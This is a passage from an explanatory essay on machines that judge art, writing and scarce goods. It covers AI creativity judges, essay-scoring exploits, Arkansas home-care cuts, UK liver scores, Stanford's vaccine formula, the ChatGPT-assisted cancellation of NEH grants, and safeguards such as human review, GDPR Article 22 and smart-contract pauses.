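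On Hume's view, a checklist for judging art at best summarizes what has pleased practiced, unprejudiced critics before. A model trained on those critics' verdicts could come closer to his standard of taste, since it might pick up distinctions they never put into words. A model trained on clicks or anonymous star ratings would learn from people who may not notice those distinctions. Anyone using a model to judge art should therefore check whose verdicts it was trained on.

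Immanuel Kant set two conditions for a judgement of taste, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* calls subjectivity and universality. Someone who finds a building beautiful speaks from her own pleasure, yet she claims that everyone else should agree. Kant denied that she could prove this by citing rules or by counting how many people like the building. So neither a program's criteria nor a model's forecast that 80% of residents will approve can prove that a building is beautiful, though the forecast could still be useful to a developer who needs tenants.

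The British philosopher Richard Wollheim added the principle that people must base judgements of aesthetic value on their own experience of the work, and can pass them on to others only within narrow limits. A program that checks a written description of a building has no such experience, and it is debatable whether a model that processes a photograph has any. The principle also limits what users can learn from the model, because a council member who reads "harmony: 8 out of 10" has not experienced that harmony herself. Critics reply that people sensibly choose films on a friend's recommendation. That seems right, but a recommendation is a weak reason to forbid someone to build.

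A machine can also help people judge for themselves. Sibley observed that critics support their opinions by getting others to see what they have seen. They point to a dark patch, make a comparison, or ask how a picture would look if one yellow were lighter. Anyone can test such a remark by looking at the picture, even if a machine made the remark. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared critiques of photographs by people and by models. Four AI judges found the critiques by the two strongest models more useful than the human ones in most paired comparisons. For weaker models, the result depended on which AI did the judging. Photographers would be better judges than these AIs of which critiques help them.

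### Do models and people like the same stories?

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a separate AI judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

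| Average rating | People, on human stories | People, on AI stories | AI judge, on human stories | AI judge, on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw no significant difference between the two groups on any of these qualities. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all of them and gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity.

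The researchers also checked whether the judge ranked the human stories in the same order as people did. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. For creativity, tau was 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the people agree on which of two random stories is more creative about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For surprise, tau was 0.01, so the judge did no better than guessing. It did best on elaboration, at 0.31. Its creativity scores followed its elaboration scores more closely than anything else, so it seems to have scored detail as creativity. The study used only one open-source judge, and a stronger model might do better.

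Fixed formulas did even worse. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording does not appear on the web. It calculates the share of words that are not part of any sequence of at least five words found on the web, repeats this for each minimum length up to twelve, and adds the eight results. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07. A random list of words would score close to the maximum of 8, because nobody has written it before. Sibley's point applies here, since new wording is typical of creative writing but doesn't make a text creative.

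Other AI judges are too harsh. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) treated an AI judge as rating a plot creative if it gave the plot at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of 150 creative plots met this threshold, and no uncreative plots did. A writing prize that paid everyone who scored 4 or more could therefore reward nearly all its entrants or almost none, depending on the model and the prompt.

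Models are more consistent when they compare works. For *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five AI judges scored 950 pieces of creative text. Their agreement on quality was 0.586, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges often gave different scores, but pairs of judges preferred opposite texts in only 3% to 8% of comparisons. This agreement does not show that the judges are right. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which concerns academic literature reviews rather than art, found that AI judges agreed with one another even on questions where they agreed poorly with experts. The researchers suspect that the judges share a preference for polished writing. The same caution applies to *SAGE* (2026), which reports more than 94% agreement among AI evaluators of literature.

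The choice of AI judge also matters. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were closer to those of two human readers than GPT-4o's were. An organisation that wants an AI judge could first run a similar comparison with its own experts.

In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that they described pictures better than they interpreted them, and that their critiques scored higher on Western art than on other art. In *CArtBench* (2026), the best model's appreciations of Chinese artworks scored about 37% as high as those by human writers, though that model was already old and the score partly rewards similarity to a reference text. Still, Holmes feared that judges would undervalue pictures made for a public unlike themselves,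 and a model that interprets Chinese painting poorly could do the same.

### Essays written for a machine

Schools and testing companies have the longest experience with machines that grade writing. In the 1960s, the American researcher Ellis Page built a program that predicted teachers' grades from things a computer could count, such as essay length and word length. It worked fairly well because students who write better also tend to write more.

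This relationship holds only while students are trying to write well. Suppose essays typically gain half a mark for every 100 extra words. A student who discovers this can add 200 words of padding and gain a full mark, even though the essay is now worse. In 2001 the Educational Testing Service, an American testing company, published a study in which it invited people to trick its scoring program. One participant got a high score by repeating the same paragraphs dozens of times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, demonstrated a program that turned a few keywords into pompous nonsense, and commercial scoring software gave the nonsense high marks.

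A current language model would probably detect a repeated paragraph. But if it rewards detail and polish, writers can add both without having anything to say. They can also ask another model for 50 versions of a story and submit the one that scores best, much as a company could test its contract clauses on a model before printing them. Testing companies often have both a person and the software read each essay. This helps against nonsense, but less against competent padding.

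### What a camera can judge in gymnastics

Machines can measure some parts of a gymnastics performance but not others. A gymnast's score combines the difficulty of the routine with a mark for execution, which starts at 10 and falls with each fault. At its world championships since 2019, the International Gymnastics Federation has used a system developed with the Japanese company Fujitsu. The system tracks the gymnast's body in three dimensions and calculates joint angles. Judges can consult it when a score is in doubt.

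A judge at floor level may have trouble seeing whether a gymnast completed a full turn, or held her leg high enough for a leap to count. These are questions of fact, and a measurement can settle them because the rules set the required angle. Women's routines on the floor and the balance beam can also lose marks for poor artistry, such as a lack of expression or a weak connection with the music. A computer could measure how closely each movement follows the beat, but this would be an unreliable measure of artistry, because a gymnast can hit every beat and still look mechanical, or deliberately move against the music to great effect.

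The division therefore works because the sport had already written down what counts as a completed skill. But if coaches trust the measured part of the score more than the judges' opinion of artistry, they will spend more training time on the measured part, even though no rule has changed.

### Predicting taste and exercising it

A model can sometimes predict what people will like, and for many purposes that is enough. A publisher with 5,000 manuscripts can use it to decide which to read first, provided that editors also read some that it ranked low. A film studio wants to know what audiences will enjoy, so it can use a good forecast directly. But the Michigan father's contract gave him a right to decide. Predicting his reaction, even perfectly, would not have been the same as letting him decide, and he might have changed his mind when he saw the portrait.

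Predictions also influence what people make. Suppose half of all painters submitting to a gallery work in a quiet style and half in a bold one. A model accepts 60% of the quiet paintings and 40% of the bold ones, and each year painters copy each style in proportion to its share of the previous year's accepted works. The bold share of submissions falls from 50% to 40% after one year, 31% after two and about 12% after five, even though the model's bias is mild and never changes.

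Tutone and colleagues warn of a similar loop in which developers train new models on the judgements of older ones and writing becomes more uniform. *LLM Review* (2026) tries to limit uniformity among AI writers by letting them criticise one another's stories but revise their own independently. However, the study used GPT-4o to judge the stories' creativity, so a preference shared by AI models could affect both the stories and how they were judged.

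Human juries also have fashions, and artists have always tried to please them. The jury of the Paris Salon, the most important art exhibition in France, rejected Manet's paintings in 1863. But he could show them that year at a separate exhibition of rejected works, and later juries had different members. If most galleries relied on the same model, a painter whose work it ranked low would get the same low ranking at most of them.

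## Should machines decide who receives scarce or vital goods?

A patient who ranks too low for a donor liver may die before another suitable one arrives. Programs already help to rank transplant patients, set hours of home care and distribute vaccines. American health insurers increasingly rely on them to decide which treatments to cover, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026).

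Robodebt and MiDAS mostly went wrong on questions that had a right answer, such as what someone had earned in a fortnight. Allocating donor livers is different because several patients may have a good claim to the same one. A doctor could give it to the patient who will otherwise die soonest, the one who would gain the most years, or the one who has waited longest, and could call any of these choices fair. "Need" and "benefit" are vague at the edges, as "vehicle" is, but they also hide a moral disagreement, because people who agree on every fact about the patients can still disagree about who should come first. Somebody has to settle this before a program can rank anyone, and the decision may look like a technical setting.

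### What counts as need in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people on low incomes live at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours of help each person should get. In 2016 the state began using a computer program that sorted people into "Resource Utilization Groups" based on their answers on an assessment form, and the group determined the hours.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost half her hours of care although her condition had not changed, according to Patient Safety Learning's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Disabled residents who sued the state alleged that the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23.

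Such systems group people by how much care similar people use. Officials can count use much more easily than need, but the two can differ. If people with a certain condition have always received too little help, they will appear to need little.

The program also contained mistakes. Kevin De Liban, the patients' legal aid lawyer, said that the calculation had left out conditions such as cerebral palsy, according to an article excerpted on Slashdot. In another reported case, an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee because the foot was missing. The answer was literally true, but the program counted it as a sign that the person needed less help. A nurse setting the hours herself would have been very unlikely to draw that conclusion.

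In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the patients' favour. The next year Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the program because it had not given the public adequate notice. His order did not settle how many hours a person with cerebral palsy ought to receive. The state adopted an emergency rule that let it continue using the program, and Griffen held it in contempt of court. The Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

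In 2019 the state replaced the program with a simpler one, which classified about 30% of existing recipients as ineligible for any care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who fought the first program, adds that many people lost their care before they could appeal, although the advocates had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. These figures come from the state's opponents, but The Markup (2020) reports similar cuts in Idaho, where some people's funds for home care fell by as much as 42% after the state adopted a comparable tool.

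Some advocates think the underlying problem is that governments do not pay for enough home care. If so, nurses with the same budget would also have had to refuse people hours of care. But they would probably have had to explain that there was not enough money, whereas the state can use a low score to present a shortage of money as a lack of need.

### How far ahead should a liver score look?

Until 2018 the UK offered donor livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. A national scheme now ranks most patients by a "transplant benefit score". NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Survival beyond five years does not affect the score.

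Suppose a woman of 30 would live 2 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a man of 64 would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one. The real score uses probabilities, but assume these figures are certain. If the score counts only the first five years, a transplant gives the woman 5 − 2 = 3 years and the man 5 − 1 = 4 years, so the man gets the liver.

| Years that count | Woman's benefit | Man's benefit | Who comes first |
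|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | Man |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | Man |
| 13 | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| 20 | 18 | 11 | Woman |
| No limit | 28 | 11 | Woman |

The patients are the same in every row. The five-year limit leaves out the years the woman could live beyond it, which are her main advantage, so the man comes out ahead because he will die sooner without help.

There are good reasons for a short limit. Statisticians can check a five-year forecast against fairly recent patients, whereas a 20-year forecast relies on people who had their operations when treatment was different. British doctors also used a five-year period before the score existed, since under earlier guidelines, transplant patients were supposed to have at least a 50% chance of living that long. With no limit, young patients would nearly always come ahead of old ones, which many people would also consider unfair.

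*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) summarises what happened after the scheme began. Livers went to older patients instead of younger ones, death rates evened out across ages, and fewer people died soon after joining the waiting list. People could disagree about whether this is a success, since some may think the old system neglected older patients and others that a 30-year-old has more to lose, and more accurate forecasts would not settle the argument.

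Less visible choices also affect the score. When statisticians tried to update it, they got what NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* calls "unexpected results", which they traced to the year when the patients used for the baseline estimates had joined the waiting list. In spring 2021 the scheme's advisory group agreed to use data from patients who joined between 2013 and 2016 instead of an earlier group. This choice of data could change who comes first when two patients have similar scores.

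### Zero points for having no location

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine for its staff and used a formula to decide who should get them first. Only seven doses went to its roughly 1,300 residents, junior doctors who treat patients while completing their training, according to Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*. That week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care in case of a surge in Covid patients. Some administrators who had little contact with patients were on the list to receive the vaccine.

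The formula gave points for age and for risks from a person's job and department. Residents rotate between departments, so they had no fixed "location" to enter and received no points for it, Palo Alto Online (2020) reported. They also lost points for being young. As with the amputee in Arkansas, the program treated missing information as if it meant there was no problem.

BigDATAwire (2020) questioned other parts of the formula. Two factors seemed to measure nearly the same thing, the rate of Covid in a job and department. Another was the share of all the hospital's Covid tests that came from people in a given job, which partly depends on how many people do that job. Suppose the hospital had carried out 10,000 tests. If 50 intensive care specialists had two tests each, their share would be 1%, while 1,000 office workers with one test each would have a share of 10%. If a larger share earned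 more points, the office workers would have scored higher on this factor even though the specialists faced far more danger.

Stanford's chief medical officer apologised and said that the low priority for residents "was not the intent at all", so this was mainly a failure to carry out a policy, unlike the liver scheme, where people disagree about the policy itself. Stanford dropped the formula and gave residents more doses. A resident told The Stanford Daily (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm*) that residents, senior doctors and heads of department had played no part in the original decisions. Any of them could probably have explained that residents do not have a fixed location.

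Other hospitals managed with simpler rules. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* describes a San Francisco hospital where a group of staff studied the guidelines and gave priority to people with the most patient contact, including janitors. That rule also leaves borderline cases, but a resident could have noticed a mistake in the rule and explained the problem in one sentence.

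### Does a grant "relate at all to DEI"?

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US agency that funds research in subjects such as history and literature. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated how closely existing grants related to DEI and similar subjects. Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated unrelated.

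In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge who later heard the case, recounts that Fox pasted the short description of each grant into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

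"DEI" is ambiguous because it can refer to policies, such as preferences in hiring, or to a subject of study, such as the history of a minority. The words "at all" in the question meant that even a loose connection counted. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a book about American women in Paris, and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city regulations. Its explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI".

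Fox used ChatGPT on grants that the staff had already cleared, so the model could add grants to the list by mistake but could not remove any that the staff had wrongly flagged. If 1,000 of the cleared grants had nothing to do with DEI and the model wrongly answered "Yes" for one in ten, it would have added 100.

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. In early April they cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over US$100 million. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including projects on the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. Another official testified that DOGE had also wanted to cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. So many of the grants would probably have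 been cancelled whatever ChatGPT answered, and its main role may have been to supply written reasons for the cancellations.

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. They violated freedom of speech by penalising viewpoints, and equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE also had no legal authority to cancel them. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. McMahon rejected this because DOGE "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt" and defined the criterion (quoted in Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

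A better prompt would not have made the cancellations lawful. A careful definition of DEI would have spared the project on the history of plastics, but DOGE would still have lacked the authority to cancel anything, and a definition that singled out projects for their viewpoint would still have been unconstitutional. Congress had also told the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minorities, so the prompt selected some projects for doing the kind of work Congress wanted supported.

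The government appealed on 6 July. In its latest ruling, on 5 August, the trial court ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees, not the 15% the plaintiffs wanted, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Second Circuit is considering the appeal, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Even a final victory for the plaintiffs may come too late for some scholars. Veltman (2026), in *NEH announces $41M in new grants*, reported that several had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it, and that in late July it was still unclear when anyone would be paid.

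### Can a program learn priorities from the public?

If the criteria involve a moral choice, an official could ask the public to make it. Researchers have tried this for kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donors are not a medical match. In the simplest exchange, each of two patients receives a kidney from the other's donor. A program searches for the best set of exchanges, using priorities that a committee has chosen.

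For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong first asked people which facts about patients, such as health or way of life, it was acceptable to use in setting priority. They then asked people to choose between pairs of invented patients and used these choices to calculate a weight for each kind of patient. One standard method assumes that the share of people who choose a patient equals her weight divided by the sum of both patients' weights. If 75% choose her, she gets three times the other patient's weight, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%.

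In simulations, the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked patients. Compared with having no priorities, that order significantly helped some kinds of patient and hurt others. A committee can therefore spend less time deciding whether a weight should be 3 or 4, but it must be able to defend the order to the patients ranked lowest.

The weights also hide a lot. If 75% of people choose the younger of two patients, everyone may slightly favour the young, or three quarters may feel strongly that age matters while the rest feel just as strongly that it shouldn't. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addressed such differences using data from the same research and a statistical model that economists had used to study car buyers. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) considers whether the preferences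 are stable. If someone would answer differently next week, the program may record a passing mood as their moral view. And if a survey offers only a choice between two patients, someone who would rather toss a coin cannot say so.

Even a stable majority can be wrong to count something against a patient. For example, many people might give a heavy drinker lower priority without asking whether he is an alcoholic who has been trying to stop. A survey can show what people prefer, but an official who uses the result to refuse someone a kidney still needs to justify the refusal to that person.

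Sometimes no ranking matches what most people want. Suppose three committee members rank three patients, Ana, Ben and Cara, by different principles.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to help the sickest | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| Wants to save the most years | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| Wants to reward the longest wait | Cara | Ana | Ben |

Two of the three committee members prefer Ana to Ben, two prefer Ben to Cara, and two prefer Cara to Ana, so whoever gets the kidney, a majority would rather have given it to someone else. If a program compares Ana with Ben and then compares the winner with Cara, Cara gets the kidney. If it starts with Ben and Cara, Ana gets it. The programmer might choose the order without knowing that it matters. A lottery would not imply that the committee had agreed, but it would ignore how ill each patient is.

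### The case for explicit criteria

Doctors and officials also favour some people over others, and they do not always write down why. An advantage of a formula is that outsiders can examine it. Because the definition of the liver score is public, anyone can work out what the five-year limit does to a patient of 30 and argue for a different limit. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated how the scheme would distribute livers by need, by expected survival after a transplant, or by the difference between the two. Nobody could run that test on the unwritten judgement of doctors in several hospitals. A formula also treats two patients with the same data alike, even if one has a more persuasive doctor.

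These advantages depend on publication, and a government can easily automate a decision without explaining it. Arkansas gave inadequate notice of its formula, and Stanford's residents did not know how the hospital was distributing vaccines. The advantages are also weaker for language models. A hospital that used one to rank patients could publish the prompt, but nobody could read the priorities from it as they can from a formula, and the ranking might change if someone rephrased the prompt.

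A formula can also make it harder to find anyone who accepts responsibility. Stanford's residents heard that an algorithm had left them out, and the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. McMahon's ruling sensibly holds whoever chooses the tool and the question responsible for the result. But establishing who had made those choices at the humanities agency took a year of litigation, including a fight over documents that the government had failed to disclose. Most patients who lose ten hours of care a week cannot pursue a case like that.

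Some people's circumstances also do not fit any list of criteria. In Britain, a national panel considers appeals for liver patients who do not meet the usual rules for joining the transplant waiting list. Between 2011 and 2020 it received 149 appeals and approved 128. Of the approved adults who received a transplant, 90% were alive five years later, so some people whom the rules would have excluded had a great deal to gain. This does not show that the rules are generally too strict, because doctors presumably appealed mainly for patients they expected to do well. Patients cannot benefit from the panel if their doctors are too busy to appeal or do not know that they can.

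### Setting the criteria and applying them

A government can let a machine apply criteria without letting it choose them. A report for the OPTN (2023), the network that oversees American transplants, describes how this works for livers. The network's policies determine how to balance fairness and medical usefulness, and a program ranks patients under those policies whenever a liver becomes available.

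In kidney exchange, people could hardly find the best combination of swaps themselves. With 200 patients, each with a willing donor, there are 19,900 possible swaps between two patients and more than 2.6 million possible three-way exchanges. Incompatible blood types would rule out many of these, but the rest still conflict, because each donor can give only one kidney. A program can search for the combination that helps the most people, and if it weren't used, some patients would die even though a match for them existed.

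Home care is much less suitable for automation. A committee might decide that everyone should have enough help "to live safely at home", but applying those words requires someone to find out whether a woman can reach her bathroom at night, or whether her daughter is about to move away. Turning the words into a fixed questionnaire settles much of what "safely" means. The legislature may believe it has kept control of the criteria when it has left an important part of them to whoever wrote the questions.

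Even for organs and vaccines, the people who set the criteria need to see the resulting list, because programmers have to make choices that no policy mentions, such as what to do with a blank field. Stanford's leaders could have found their mistake before vaccinations began by counting the residents on their list.

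## Which safeguards limit the harm, and what do they cost?

Automated systems fail in different ways, so a safeguard that works against one failure may do nothing about another.

| What goes wrong | Example | Safeguard that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials misread the law | Robodebt | Publishing the interpretation before using it |
| The code departs from a rule that everyone accepts | Colorado's benefits system | Testing on cases with known answers |
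| The rule fits an unusual person badly | The amputee in Arkansas | A reviewer with time and authority |
| The person cannot answer an accusation | MiDAS | Notice and a hearing before enforcement |
| Money leaves before anyone can act | The DAO | Withdrawal limits and a pause function |
| Reasonable readers disagree | Zelensky's jacket | Sending the case to a named person |

### Can a reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

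As a safeguard, governments most often promise that a person will check the machine's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for such checks. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word. Green found that these documents rarely cite evidence that people can check the decisions effectively, and that most of the research suggests they can't.

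People tend to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, and to miss problems it does not flag. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often err in the other direction by detaining defendants whom a risk program recommends releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one of the few encouraging results, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a program's errors.

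Much of this research concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The reviewer cannot look up the answer, and the program may forecast better than she does. An officer checking an encoded rule often has an easier task, because she can compare an averaged income with a payslip. Green's evidence is therefore weaker against this kind of review, though Colorado's staff still approved a great many wrong decisions.

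Reviewers need the original evidence, enough time to read it, and the authority to overrule the program. Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they recorded their own decision before seeing the program's. He wants agencies to test reviewers and the program together before adopting it, first with members of the public and then with staff. After adoption, an agency could keep testing by planting files with known errors, as Catala's designers did with their bug, and counting how many the reviewers find.

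Proper review takes a lot of staff time. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year and spends 15 minutes reviewing each needs 25,000 hours, or about 16 people who each work 1,600 hours a year. If it allows one minute per decision, one person can do the work but will have time to do little more than sign each decision.

Weak review also shifts blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

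Green would make the agency's leaders justify the program in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this for surveillance technology. The procedure takes time, and it works only if the written justification is honest, and the Cabinet paper on Robodebt was not. But if the government had published that paper, welfare lawyers might have asked how the agency planned to calculate the debts.

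### What can an affected person demand?

The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people some power to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions when a contract makes automation necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

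The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation can add an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. European regulators have said that such approval does not count as human involvement, but an outsider may find it hard to prove that the employee is rubber-stamping decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a related loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision it had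 to explain. The same reasoning might extend to a language model that writes drafts for an official who nearly always signs them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the assessor could tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the assessor considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

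Telling a customer "You would have passed with an income of €1,800" helps if their recorded income is wrong, but it does not reveal a bad rule. A Robodebt recipient told only that a lower yearly income would have cleared her would not know that the agency had averaged her income. She would also need to know the principle behind the decision. When a language model makes the decision, its stated reasons may not reveal that principle.

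Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola have used these rights successfully. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. But the drivers had to go to court, and Green notes that many people do not know about such rights or cannot afford to use them. People also usually exercise these rights only after the decision has harmed them.

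The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns that a company could then call automation necessary simply because it had designed its service that way. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against the package. But in March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text between member states' governments seemed to have dropped the change.

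Those governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

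Even if Article 22 stayed the same, other parts of the package could make decisions harder to challenge. One proposal would let an employer resist a worker's request for personal data if the worker wanted it for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence in an employment dispute. A separate EU law gives platform workers a right to human review of automated decisions. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that these workers would keep this right but could lose some of the evidence they need to use it.

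### Who may stop a smart contract?

A legal right to human intervention achieves little unless someone has the technical means to intervene. Developers can give a smart contract a pause function, which lets certain people block new transactions, or an upgrade key, which lets them replace the code. They often split the upgrade key among several people so that using it requires, for example, the agreement of any four out of seven.

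In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the company Oasis to retrieve cryptocurrency stolen a year earlier from a service called Wormhole. The thief had used Oasis's smart contracts, and the people who controlled those contracts changed them to move about US$225 million out of the thief's control. This helped the victims, but the same people could have moved an honest customer's money in the same way.

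Many projects delay upgrades for several days so that users who dislike a change can withdraw their money first. The delay also slows repairs. In 2021 a faulty update caused Compound, a lending service, to pay some users far too many of its tokens, and about US$80 million was initially at risk. Compound could not stop the payments quickly because every change to its code had to go through a seven-day process.

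Projects can reduce this problem by letting a pause take effect immediately but delaying upgrades. Whoever controls the pause can then freeze the money but not take it. A freeze can still hurt customers. If the price of a customer's collateral falls during the pause, she cannot add more, and the program may sell the collateral as soon as it restarts.

A pause is also useless if the theft finishes before anyone notices, and many exploits take a single transaction. A limit on withdrawals slows a theft even when nobody is watching. Suppose a fund holds US$50 million and its program releases at most US$1 million an hour. If the staff notice a theft after three hours and pause the program, the fund loses at most US$3 million instead of everything. The limit hurts customers most in a panic, when many want their money at once and have to queue.

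The EU requires some smart contracts to include a way to stop them. Article 36 of its Data Act covers programs that carry out agreements to share data, such as a farmer's agreement to sell readings from her tractor to an insurer. It would not have covered The DAO or Mango Markets. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article requires access controls, a record of transactions and code, a safe way to terminate or interrupt the program, and consistency between the program and the agreement.

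The Digital Omnibus would delete these requirements. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, supports the deletion. It objects that the law does not define terms such as "robustness", and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. Article 36 remained in force in late November because the Omnibus was still pending in Parliament.

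The complaint about undefined terms is fair, since developers have to show that they comply. The technical objection is weaker, because a pause function does not alter past entries on a blockchain and many smart contracts already have one. Article 36 does conflict with the wish to have nobody in charge. That seems a small loss for two companies that share data under an ordinary agreement, but the requirement would defeat the purpose of a program that strangers use precisely because nobody controls it.

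Parties who know each other can also agree to a clause that makes their written terms prevail over the code. Suppose a misplaced decimal point makes a program pay a supplier US$90,000 instead of US$9,000. The clause doesn't stop the payment, but the buyer can sue for the difference without arguing about what the code meant. The clause should also name who decides disputes and set a deadline for complaints, or the supplier may face a claim years later. The clause helps very little against an anonymous thief, because the buyer cannot find the thief.

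Rescuers also need terms set in advance. The volunteers who emptied The DAO to protect its investors could offer only their word that they would return the money. The Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security researchers, has since published an agreement that projects can adopt before any attack. It lets outsiders take money from a program already under attack if they send it to an address the project has chosen, and they receive a reward the project has set. Spalletta, by contrast, negotiated his "bounty" while he held Uranium's money. A project that offers 10% pays US$5 million for a US$50 million rescue unless it sets a cap, but a low cap makes theft more tempting. The agreement also can't bind prosecutors, so they could still charge a rescuer.

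### When should models pass a case to a person?

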